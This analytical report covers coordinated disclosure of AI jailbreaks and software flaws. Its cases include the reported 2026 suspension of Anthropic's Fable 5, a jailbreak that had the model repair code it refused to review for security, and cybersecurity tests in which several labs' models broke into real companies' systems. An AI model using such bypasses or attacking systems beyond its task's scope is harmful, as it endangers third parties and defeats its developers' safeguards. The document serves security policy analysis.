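AI Frontiers warns that a vendor's safe harbour may not cover jailbreaks if the vendor excludes them from its security channels. Researchers outside vendors' bounty programmes may therefore be about as unsure of their protection as they were in 2024.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing.

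Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations helped test Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the testing took thousands of hours, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned at launch that people would probably find narrower ones.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found what they considered a jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials scheduled to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended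 Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. That afternoon the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, access to either model.

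The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company couldn't check its users' nationality, it cut off everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. The Record describes this as the first known use of export controls to remove AI software from public access. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress had not designed the underlying powers for AI systems that people use over the internet.

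Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the first talks ended without agreement. On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic gives its account of the changes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### Three views of how serious the finding was

**Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow.** On the day of the order, the company described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that identified a few minor, known flaws. On 30 June it gave more detail, including that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

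By then Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, not the abilities that set Mythos apart.

**The government considered any such bypass serious.** David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, published the administration's account on 13 June. He wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks argued that a bypass could hardly be minor, because only Fable 5's safeguards separated the public from a cyberweapon. IAPP quotes a senior official who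 told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort".

**Moussouris did not think Amazon's report showed a bypass.** Anthropic had asked her to review the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, which she runs, she wrote that the researchers had used code containing known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it. The researchers then did several steps by hand to turn the repairs into scripts that tested them.

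Moussouris argued that finding, fixing and testing flaws is the most valuable help a model can give defenders, and predicted that any attempt to block it would make the model less useful to them. But Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for flaws to exploit.

The published evidence favours the view that the finding was minor, though most of it comes from Anthropic or an expert Anthropic chose. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models. The government published no technical case for its view, but one official called the reviewer, Moussouris, a "radical Democrat". She had served on two government cybersecurity advisory bodies.

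### What a shared measure could have settled

Anthropic compared the jailbroken model with other available models and found almost no uplift, while the government looked at what Mythos could do if its safeguards failed. The government treated evidence that one safeguard had failed as a warning about the others. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats, because none had reached the level of Mythos.

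Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale they could have used to identify where they differed. Anthropic acknowledged afterwards that developers had no common standard for deciding which jailbreaks were urgent, and governments had none for deciding when to act. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Anthropic drafted after the dispute, gives its lowest rating to a jailbreak with no capability gain. But the government could have rejected that rating by choosing a different baseline, so a scale would have helped only if both sides had accepted it and an independent scorer in advance.

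Secrecy made the disagreement harder to resolve. Stamos organized an open letter against the controls, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported nearly 150 signatures from security leaders. Moussouris wrote that colleagues who signed had not yet read Amazon's report. The order gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

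Outsiders could have learned from a short public summary how many flaws the model found, how many were already known and whether weaker models found them too. This information would not have helped an attacker. Anthropic did not publish the full comparison with other models until 30 June, after the service had been unavailable for more than two weeks.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order, so even a perfect measure might not have prevented it. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials suspected a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Post also reported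 that trust between Anthropic and the US national security establishment had suffered after the company added about 50 organizations to a list of Mythos users that the government had approved.

The government's deadline also left no time for the usual steps of coordinated disclosure. Transluce generally allows a developer up to 60 days, but Anthropic says it had 90 minutes to respond to a concern that nobody had explained. If a private report can lead to a shutdown the next day, vendors have less reason to invite outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and researchers who only want a fix may hesitate to involve the government. A clearinghouse would therefore need an agreement on what governments may do with a report during the embargo, with an exception for attacks already under way.

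Anthropic says its fix, a new classifier, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that she had predicted this outcome. If Anthropic's figure is right, she was wrong to say that nobody could meaningfully fix the reported behaviour, but Anthropic's own account supports her point about the harm to defenders.

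### The sharing rule in Project Glasswing

Confidentiality had caused a different problem for Anthropic a month earlier. About 50 organizations had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and the first partners had to keep their findings within the programme. They could report a flaw to Anthropic but couldn't warn other companies that might have it too.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Computing that the participating organizations had asked for this protection (*Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*). A bank that finds a vulnerability in its own systems, for example, does not want anyone to hear of it before the bank has fixed it.

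The rule made less sense for flaws in software that many organizations share. If the bank found a flaw in an open-source component that a thousand other companies use, it could repair its own copy, but under the original rule it could not warn those companies or the volunteers who maintain the component. They would have to wait for Anthropic to warn them. Critics complained that smaller organizations outside the programme remained exposed.

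In May 2026 Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that partners may also share tools and code from the programme and reveal that they take part in it. They must still follow responsible disclosure practices. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* interprets these as including reasonable time for patching and limits on details that would help an attacker.

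Anthropic faced pressure from several sources before the change. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Amodei that no contract should stop an organization from warning others about urgent cyber risks. His letter cannot have first prompted the change, since Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before. The Next Web reports that financial regulators had been privately pressing for wider sharing. Anthropic's stated reason for the original rule also applied mainly to the programme's early stages.

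The new terms let partners share findings but do not require them to. A company that finds a flaw in a common component may still fix its own copy and say nothing, perhaps because a warning would help its competitors or reveal how it uses Mythos. Partners also still see Mythos's findings before everyone else. Requiring partners to report flaws in shared software to its maintainer within a fixed number of days would protect outsiders better, while still letting partners keep quiet about flaws in systems that only they use.

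### One testing failure and four announcements

Separate disclosures can hide a problem that several companies share. In May 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The companies announced the breaches separately, and many people thought they were unrelated. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that a single contractor, Irregular, had run the tests and later confirmed that all the breaches were part of the same issue.

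OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. OpenAI's models had been told they were in a simulation, but the test systems had live internet access. The models attacked real targets while following the exercise's instructions. Irregular told the developers in late July, and the public announcements followed over seven weeks. Google was last, confirming in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems.

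Constantin argues that the timing changed how people understood the events. The models look dangerously capable if four companies each lose control of one, but if one contractor misconfigures a test, the main lesson is about how AI companies supervise their contractors. The shared cause does not make the breaches harmless, and a model that can break into a real company by accident is still capable. But readers needed to know about that cause to judge how much each announcement added.

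A common disclosure date could have worked in different ways.

| Plan | When the public first hears of a breach | When it learns that the cause was shared |
|---|---|---|
| Each company announces separately, as happened | When the fastest company is ready | When Irregular confirms it, seven weeks later |
| All four wait for the slowest | Seven weeks later | The same day |
| All four issue a short joint notice, then publish their own reports | When they have agreed on the basic facts | The same day |

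Waiting for the slowest company would have given a complete picture but delayed all the news by seven weeks. The joint notice looks like the best plan. It could have named the contractor, explained that test systems had been connected to the internet by mistake, and given a date for the full reports. Irregular's other customers and other testing firms could then have checked their own tests. No company would have been better off for disclosing later than the others.

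A common disclosure date could not have prevented the breaches or made up for the weeks between May and Irregular's warning. The organizations whose systems the models entered should also be told immediately, whatever date the companies choose for public disclosure.

Irregular was well placed to propose a joint notice because it knew which developers were affected, but a contractor may owe each client confidentiality and has little reason to publicize its own mistake. AI companies could solve this in their testing contracts by requiring the contractor to tell all affected clients about a shared failure on the same day and to set a date for a joint statement. The usual argument for an embargo, that early disclosure helps attackers, would rarely justify a long wait, because an attacker can do almost nothing with the news that test systems were connected to the internet once the contractor has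 disconnected them.

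## How long should technical details stay private?

Researchers can disclose almost immediately that a test was misconfigured, but they usually have to keep a software flaw private while the vendor writes a patch. The embargo gives the vendor time to protect users before most attackers learn of the flaw. However, anyone else who finds it in the meantime can attack users who don't know they are at risk.

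For years the usual limit in software security was 90 days. In November 2026 both Anthropic and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, announced shorter limits. Their main reason was that AI has made rediscovery more likely.

### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

The simplest way to estimate this risk is to assume that the chance of rediscovery is the same every day. The chance that someone else finds the flaw within a period T is then:

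**1 − exp(−rT)**

Here r is the rate of rediscovery, T is the length of the embargo in the same unit of time, and exp is the exponential function. The rate is slightly higher than the share of flaws that others find in one unit of time. If they find 20% in a month, r is −ln(0.8), or about 0.22 per month.

The best-known estimate comes from RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), which studied more than 200 exploits that a private group held between 2002 and 2016. If the group had checked its stockpile once a year and thrown out every flaw that outsiders had found and published, it would have discarded a median of 5.76% of them each year. This makes r about 0.059 per year, so the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4%. With checks every 90 days instead, the median was 0.87%.

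If others found 20% of flaws each month, an invented figure, the chance of someone else finding a given flaw during a 90-day embargo would be 49%, compared with about 1.4% at RAND's rate.

| Assumed rate | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's median, 5.7% a year | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| RAND's average exploit life, 6.9 years | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 20% a year | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
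| 20% a month (invented) | 20% | 36% | 49% |

The second row also comes from Ablon and Bogart, who used a constant-rate model to estimate how long an exploit lasts before outsiders publish the flaw behind it. An average life of 6.9 years implies that outsiders publish flaws at more than twice the median rate. Part of the gap may exist because a median gives little weight to the years in which outsiders found many of the flaws.

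*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports that, in a set of more than 4,300 flaws, at least two parties independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year. The third row uses the top of that range. Among the Android flaws, others had found 20% within 90 days and just over 21% within 120 days. Rediscoveries seem to cluster soon after the first discovery, perhaps because several people are searching the same code with the same tools. The formula's constant rate, taken from a yearly figure, can therefore understate the risk in the first weeks, which an embargo covers.

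The RAND estimate is probably too low for another reason. Jason Healey of Columbia University told The Intercept (2017) that it counts only rediscoveries that became public. Critics of government stockpiles worry about the rediscoveries that other governments and criminals keep secret.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that rediscovery has become more common, but it does not give a new value for r. Anthropic reports a higher rate without giving a number. Google receives 15 times as many duplicate reports through its bug bounty as it did in 2023, but duplicates would increase even at a constant rediscovery rate if people sent more reports.

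The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes several cases collected by Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare. When Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April 2026, he learned that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks. In another case, a researcher and the groups that distribute Linux agreed to keep a flaw in the system private for five days. Within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready, other people who had independently found the same type of flaw published it. Anand chose these cases to argue for change, so they don't show what happens to a typical flaw.

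### When a shorter deadline helps

A shorter deadline protects people only if it makes the vendor release a patch sooner. If the deadline passes before the patch is ready, publication reveals an open flaw to every attacker. A high rate of rediscovery therefore does not by itself justify a short deadline.

The next table shows the number of days on which an outsider knows about the flaw and no patch exists. Each day of the embargo counts in proportion to the chance that someone else has already found the flaw, and each day after publication counts in full. The patch dates are invented.

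| Deadline and date of the patch | At RAND's median rate | At 20% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day deadline, patch on day 80 | 0.5 days | 20 days |
| 30-day deadline, patch on day 30 | 0.1 days | 3 days |
| 30-day deadline, patch on day 45 | 15 days | 18 days |
| 30-day deadline, patch on day 80 | 50 days | 53 days |

At RAND's rate, the 30-day deadline does harm unless the vendor meets it almost exactly. At a rate of 20% a month, it reduces exposure as long as the patch arrives by day 46. The table makes short deadlines look better than they are, because it counts a day when one outsider knows about the flaw the same as a day when everybody does.

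### From patch to exploit

Many finders also keep details private for a while after the patch is out, because users need time to install it. Attackers can see from the patch what the vendor changed, but they still have to turn this into a working exploit.

The developers in the RAND study needed a median of 22 days to build an exploit once they had found a flaw, and finished almost a third of them in a week or less. In 2026, with the help of a language model, Anand built a working exploit in 30 minutes from the published patches for React, a common framework for building websites. The Decoder reports that experienced specialists used to need days for this. RAND's figure is a median for a whole stockpile and Anand's is a single case, so comparing them doesn't reliably measure the speed-up.

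Project Zero and Anthropic drew different conclusions from this change. Project Zero now assumes that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the patch appears, and calls this "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". It has stopped waiting for users to install patches because it believes the delay gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, down from 45.

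How long to withhold technical details depends on which attackers matter most. Skilled attackers can work from the patch, so withholding the details barely slows them. Less skilled attackers may still need the write-up, and a month's delay protects users from them. That protection shrinks if a language model can work out the attack from the patch for anyone who asks.

### The changes of November 2026

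From 2021, Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave vendors 90 days to release a patch. If a vendor met that deadline, Project Zero published the technical details 30 days after the patch. Otherwise, it published them on day 90. In the policy's example, a vendor releases a patch on day 47 and Project Zero publishes the details on day 77.

Project Zero replaced this rule on 13 November 2026 with a policy called Full X, where X is the number of days between the report and publication. X starts at 90, then falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* gives these dates.

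| Patch released | Details under 90 + 30 | Under Full 90 | Under Full 60 | Under Full 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, before the patch |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60, before the patch | Day 30, before the patch |

The new policy initially keeps details private for longer when a vendor is quick. Pressure on slow vendors increases in 2027 and 2028.

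Three days later, Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it would shorten the deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for all others. The new limits apply to flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. If a maintainer does not respond, Anthropic will turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

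Both organizations argue that a flaw no longer stays secret for months. Anthropic adds that AI models can help write the fixes, so maintainers should need less time. Project Zero also says it now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. It can no longer negotiate with vendors over each one, so it has dropped most of its exceptions.

OpenAI declines to commit to strict publication dates in its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software.

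| | Anthropic, from January 2027 | Project Zero | OpenAI, policy of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 or 45 days | 90 days, falling to 30 by 2028 | None |
| Wait after a patch | Usually 30 days for full details | None | Usually until the vendor consents |
| Role of severity | Determines the deadline | None | A dispute over severity may lead OpenAI to publish |
| Extra time | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress; more for software that is hard to update | Rarely, for hardware | Case by case |
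| Flaw already under attack | 7 days, with up to 7 more | A separate Google policy applies | OpenAI may publish without consent |

Project Zero leaves severity out of its deadlines because it believes severity affects how much harm users suffer but not how likely attackers are to find a flaw. The exposure table supports this up to a point. If a flaw is ten times as harmful, each day of exposure does ten times as much harm, whether the exposure comes from rediscovery or from publication, so the best deadline stays the same. Severity does matter if vendors can speed up for a few flaws but not for all of them, because a shorter deadline for serious flaws then helps a busy maintainer decide what to fix first.

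Severity ratings can also lead to disputes. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* states that the company will generally accept the maintainer's view of a flaw's severity. A maintainer who wants more time could rate a serious flaw as moderate and gain 15 days. Project Zero avoids this problem only because it reports flaws it has already judged substantial.

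OpenAI's policy avoids publishing an unfixed flaw just because a deadline has passed. But it gives vendors no deadline to work towards, a weakness that critics also saw in CERT's early practice. OpenAI can publish if a vendor is unresponsive or unlikely to act, but it decides when that is the case, so neither the vendor nor the public can predict when it will publish.

A fixed deadline does not guarantee publication. When Anthropic announced the shorter limits, it acknowledged that some serious flaws had already passed its old 90-day limit without being published. Garrity had noticed this months earlier in Anthropic's public hash ledger. Anthropic gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

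### Finding is faster than fixing

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, according to its disclosure dashboard. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629, about 12% of the flaws it had reported.

Findings also piled up before they were reported. Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had then gone to maintainers. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 reports directly, without outside review. It says that people's capacity to check findings limits how many it can report.

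**Only 12% of the flaws have patches so far, but maintainers may still fix the other 88%.** Patches take time, and many of the reports may be recent. Suppose Anthropic sent 100 reports in the first month and doubled the number every month, and maintainers patched every flaw exactly three months after hearing of it. After six months, Anthropic would have sent 6,300 reports. Only the 700 from the first three months, or 11%, would have patches, even though maintainers would eventually fix every flaw.

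The ratio is also low because the total includes reports that will never lead to a patch. Some of the 3,225 direct reports may be false alarms, and maintainers may decide some real flaws are not worth fixing. Maintainers may also have released fixes that Anthropic has not noticed. But a patch does not protect users until they install it, and the dashboard does not measure how many have.

Anthropic could show the true speed of patching by grouping the reports by month and giving the share patched after 30, 60 and 90 days. Ablon and Bogart used a similar method, survival analysis, to avoid assuming that exploits still secret when their study ended would stay secret forever.

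Project Zero's experience looks very different. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Natalie Silvanovich, a Project Zero engineer, who wrote that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw the team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except for one that took 31. The two records are compatible because Project Zero says it reports only flaws with a demonstrated effect on security, while Anthropic sends thousands of reports, many of which nobody outside the company has checked. A project that can fix the flaw in one good report within a month may not be able to handle fifty reports in that time.

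### The burden on maintainers

Volunteers maintain much open-source software. AI has already multiplied the reports they receive, and short deadlines add to their work. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". The same article cites the company VulnCheck's count of 100,000 flaws discovered in 2026, more than double the total for 2025.

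The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. They also worried that a strict deadline could make them fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones reported by others, and that vendors unable to meet it might stop trying.

Project Zero responded by phasing in the change over more than a year. It accepts that secrecy still has some short-term value, but thinks it has less than before. It answers the worry about volunteers with Silvanovich's figures, but these cover only Project Zero's own reports, and a maintainer has to deal with reports from everyone.

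Anthropic offers maintainers more direct help. It promises guidance with every report and, where it can, a proposed patch. It also promises to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large number of flaws. Maintainers can apply to use its models for free. These measures address the workload, which is arguably a bigger problem than the disclosure date. But someone still has to check that an AI-written patch is correct and does not break anything else.

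GNOME, a volunteer project that makes a desktop for Linux, shortened its disclosure deadline to 30 days for reports from August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window* (2026). Michael Catanzaro, who tracked the project's security reports, chose the deadline himself. He had noticed that maintainers either fixed a valid flaw within a few weeks or left it until the old deadline, so the remaining weeks of secrecy achieved little. But he thought immediate disclosure, which the Linux kernel project had adopted for reports that seemed to come from AI, would put too much pressure on maintainers.

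Catanzaro also announced that he would stop tracking new reports on 1 November, after more than five years of clerical work that had worn him down. Nobody else was doing the job. His case supports Hutchins's warning about exhaustion, but the shorter deadline was not the cause.

AI can also make an embargo harder to keep. Jeremy Stanley, an open-source maintainer, wrote in an April 2026 message on the website of Openwall (2026) that maintainers now use language models to develop fixes and write security notices. He worried that public AI services could compromise the secrecy of embargoed flaws. A maintainer who pastes a secret report into such a service has shared it with another company. Projects could reduce this risk by running a model on their own computers or using a service that promises not to keep what users enter.

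### Do deadlines make vendors patch faster?

The argument for short deadlines depends on vendors responding to them. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that vendors release patches sooner when a flaw becomes public, and that the effect is larger for severe flaws. This supports the full disclosure movement's old claim that publicity puts pressure on vendors.

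The data, which cover flaws from 2001 to 2003, are difficult to interpret. A simple comparison shows that vendors took longer to fix publicly disclosed flaws than privately reported ones. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?*, a 2016 reanalysis on the blog The Shape of Code, suggests that this is because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix those first.

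After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blogger concluded that private disclosure made patches take 35% longer, or 63% longer in a revised model. Unlike Arora and colleagues, he found a smaller effect for severe flaws. But his conclusion is doubtful, because his printed results seem to show that private disclosure made patches arrive sooner. His combined coefficient for private disclosure is positive, which normally means faster patches in the kind of model he used. He also warned that the model fitted the data very poorly.

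Arora and colleagues compared flaws that were public with flaws that were not, so even if they are right, their findings may not apply to deadlines. A deadline is only a threat to publish, and a vendor may respond differently to a threat than to publication itself. Vendors in 2001 also had far fewer reports to deal with.

By 2020, vendors were meeting Project Zero's 90-day deadline for fixing the flaws it reported in 97.7% of cases, according to Security Magazine. This is consistent with vendors timing their fixes to meet the deadline, but there is no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline.

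A change Project Zero made that year had less encouraging results. It began publishing on day 90 regardless of when the patch came out, so that vendors who patched early would gain more time for users to install the update. The Verge's *Google Project Zero will give a 30-day grace period* reported in 2021, when the policy changed again, that the team had seen no significant change in how fast vendors wrote patches. The first stage of Full X is almost the same rule. If vendors speed up this time, it will probably be because X falls to 60 and then 30.

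### Deadlines for flaws with no complete fix

These policies all assume that somebody can eventually protect users. With a jailbreak, it may be unclear whether users are protected. Suppose a vendor adds a filter that cuts a prompt's success rate from 80% to 5%. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times still has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, so a researcher can reasonably disagree if the vendor calls the flaw fixed.

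Project Zero had similar arguments with software vendors, some of which now protect users by temporarily switching off part of a program. It decided to keep tracking whether a flaw was fixed but to publish on the same date either way. Similarly, the fictional team with the four chatbots could announce a publication deadline in advance, such as Transluce's 60 days, so that nobody would have to agree on whether the jailbreak was fixed. It could then publish the success rates before and after the vendors' changes and describe what each vendor did.

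The full prompt needs a different rule, because publishing it on day 60 would give attackers a tool that still works one time in 20. The team should set a date to review whether to keep withholding it, without promising to release it.

Rediscovery can change the result of that review. In the earlier example of a prompt for an open-weight model, publication made sense only if p, the chance that attackers already had the prompt, was above 95%, and p started at 60%. If others find the prompt at a rate of 20% a month, p passes 95% after a little over nine months. At RAND's rate, it takes about 35 years.

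These dates are rough because nobody has measured r for jailbreaks, and it must vary widely, since some models' safeguards are much harder to break than others. Before relying on the formula, the team should look for signs that the prompt is circulating.

**Open-weight models have no patch date from which to count a disclosure delay.** The nearest precedent may be hardware. Project Zero gave extra time for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, which people can't replace as easily as they update a program. Anthropic will likewise agree a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. In these cases, a longer embargo gives defenders time to finish difficult fixes, but no embargo lets them fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

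The businesses that run the model can still add a filter, but they need a warning to know they should. A long embargo on the warning would hurt them without stopping the attackers who already have the prompt. The team could give the developer and the main hosting companies a few weeks to prepare, then publish the warning. It could reconsider whether to publish the prompt when something relevant changes, for example when a new version of the model is released or the prompt appears on a public forum.

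The team might also tell the public that a report exists before giving any details. Project Zero has done this on a trial basis since 2025 (Willis, 2025). About a week after reporting a flaw, it names the vendor and product and gives the date the deadline expires. For software this reveals little, because a large program has many places to search. Announcing that someone has found a universal jailbreak for a named chatbot reveals more, because anyone can start trying prompts at once. The team could instead announce that it has notified several AI companies and give the publication date, without naming the products.

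For the fictional team, the timetable might look like this.

| Day | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Sends reports to the four vendors and the companies that host the open-weight model |
| 30 | Retests all four models, and warns the public about the open-weight model if its main hosts have added filters |
| 60 | Publishes the success rates, a general warning and the retest results, whether or not every vendor has acted |
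| 60 to 90 | Explains in general terms why the safeguards fail, once any vendor that is making progress has had a little more time |
| 365 | Reviews the decision to withhold the prompts, or does so earlier if they appear elsewhere |

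## Does withholding details reduce misuse, and what does it cost research?

The fictional team plans to keep its prompts private for at least a year. This is worthwhile only if secrecy stops or slows some attackers and that benefit outweighs the loss to other researchers. There is little direct evidence on either point, but there is some evidence on what researchers release.

### What researchers release

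*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reviews 54 papers on offensive AI agents. In these systems, a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a break-in, sometimes with a person approving each step.

They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 215 papers, of which 35 met their criteria. Because Scopus misses many preprints, they also screened 186 papers that cited two early, influential studies, and added 19 of them. Every paper had to present a working agent and report results from running it. They excluded benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and tools that only write exploits.

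Happe coded each paper on eleven points, such as whether it mentioned dual use and whether it gave advice to defenders. Two language models coded the papers separately as a check, and the two authors settled any disagreements.

The papers split evenly between releasing and withholding.

| What the authors did | Papers | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Published the code | 21 | Released |
| Printed attack prompts but did not publish the code | 6 | Released |
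| Withheld the code or restricted access, for security reasons | 4 | Withheld |
| Said nothing about availability | 23 | Withheld |

Only four of the 27 papers in the second group gave security as the reason. Security may also have been the reason for the other 23, or the researchers may have wanted to sell the software or never got round to publishing it. The even split therefore does not mean that half the field deliberately withholds dangerous material.

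Authors who released code or prompts mentioned dual use in 19 of 27 papers (70%), compared with 12 of 27 (44%) for those who released neither. Authors who publish an attack tool may feel they have to justify it. The type of publication may also explain part of the difference, because the preprints came with code or prompts more often than the Scopus papers (68% against 40%) and discussed ethics more. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 70% against 44% about one time in ten.

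Few papers in either group took concrete steps to protect the public. Happe and Cito counted four concrete countermeasures: restricting access for security reasons, reporting a software flaw, reporting a safeguard bypass, and giving defenders advice specific to language models. Although 31 papers (57%) mentioned dual use, only eight (15%) took any of these steps, four in each group. **The papers that withheld material took no other concrete step.** With general security advice included, 11 of the papers that released their material offered some protection, compared with seven of those that withheld it.

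Researchers took more care over their own experiments. In 91% of the papers, they described how they kept the agent from causing damage during testing. In nine papers, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of them reported telling the model's developer.

A review of papers can't show how much harm the research caused or prevented. Happe and Cito recorded what authors wrote and treated a missing item as a gap in reporting rather than proof of misconduct. An author may have warned a developer privately without saying so in the paper. The review also doesn't show whether anyone used the 21 published programs in a real attack. Most of the agents automated known attacks, and only one paper reported a new software flaw, so some of the programs may have given attackers very little help.

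### GPT-2's staged release

The best-documented attempt to delay misuse by withholding an AI system is OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but withheld the larger versions because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. It released the model in four stages over nine months.

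| Date in 2019 | Size of the model released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper describing GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A standard legal agreement for sharing models with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for text written by GPT-2 |

OpenAI used the delay in releasing GPT-2 to study the model's risks with four research institutions. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found its output. The largest model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72. OpenAI said this small increase made it more willing to release the largest model.

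OpenAI also watched online forums where people had organized disinformation and hate campaigns. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that some people there discussed misusing GPT-2 but showed little technical understanding, and that the discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse, though it warned that it could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reported "no successful deployments" by the less skilled groups OpenAI monitored.

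These findings do not show that the delay worked. GPT-2 may have been too weak to interest attackers. Threat analysts told OpenAI that language models might not be worth a large investment for skilled groups, because nobody had shown that they were much better than existing ways of producing text. If so, releasing everything in February might have been just as harmless. Nobody released a comparable model all at once under the same conditions, so the outcomes of the two approaches cannot be compared.

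Withholding the model may have increased interest in misusing it. CSET recalled that OpenAI's refusal to publish the full model drew more attention than the quality of the model's writing. OpenAI found through monitoring that talk of misuse followed media coverage. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard, although the talk led to little actual misuse.

### Outside copies of GPT-2

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had released a model of the largest size. Two Brown University master's students then released one before OpenAI did, to show that others could do the same. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the students had no earlier experience with language models. They adapted code from the Grover project and used computing time worth about $50,000, with support from Google. Their model performed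 about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tested.

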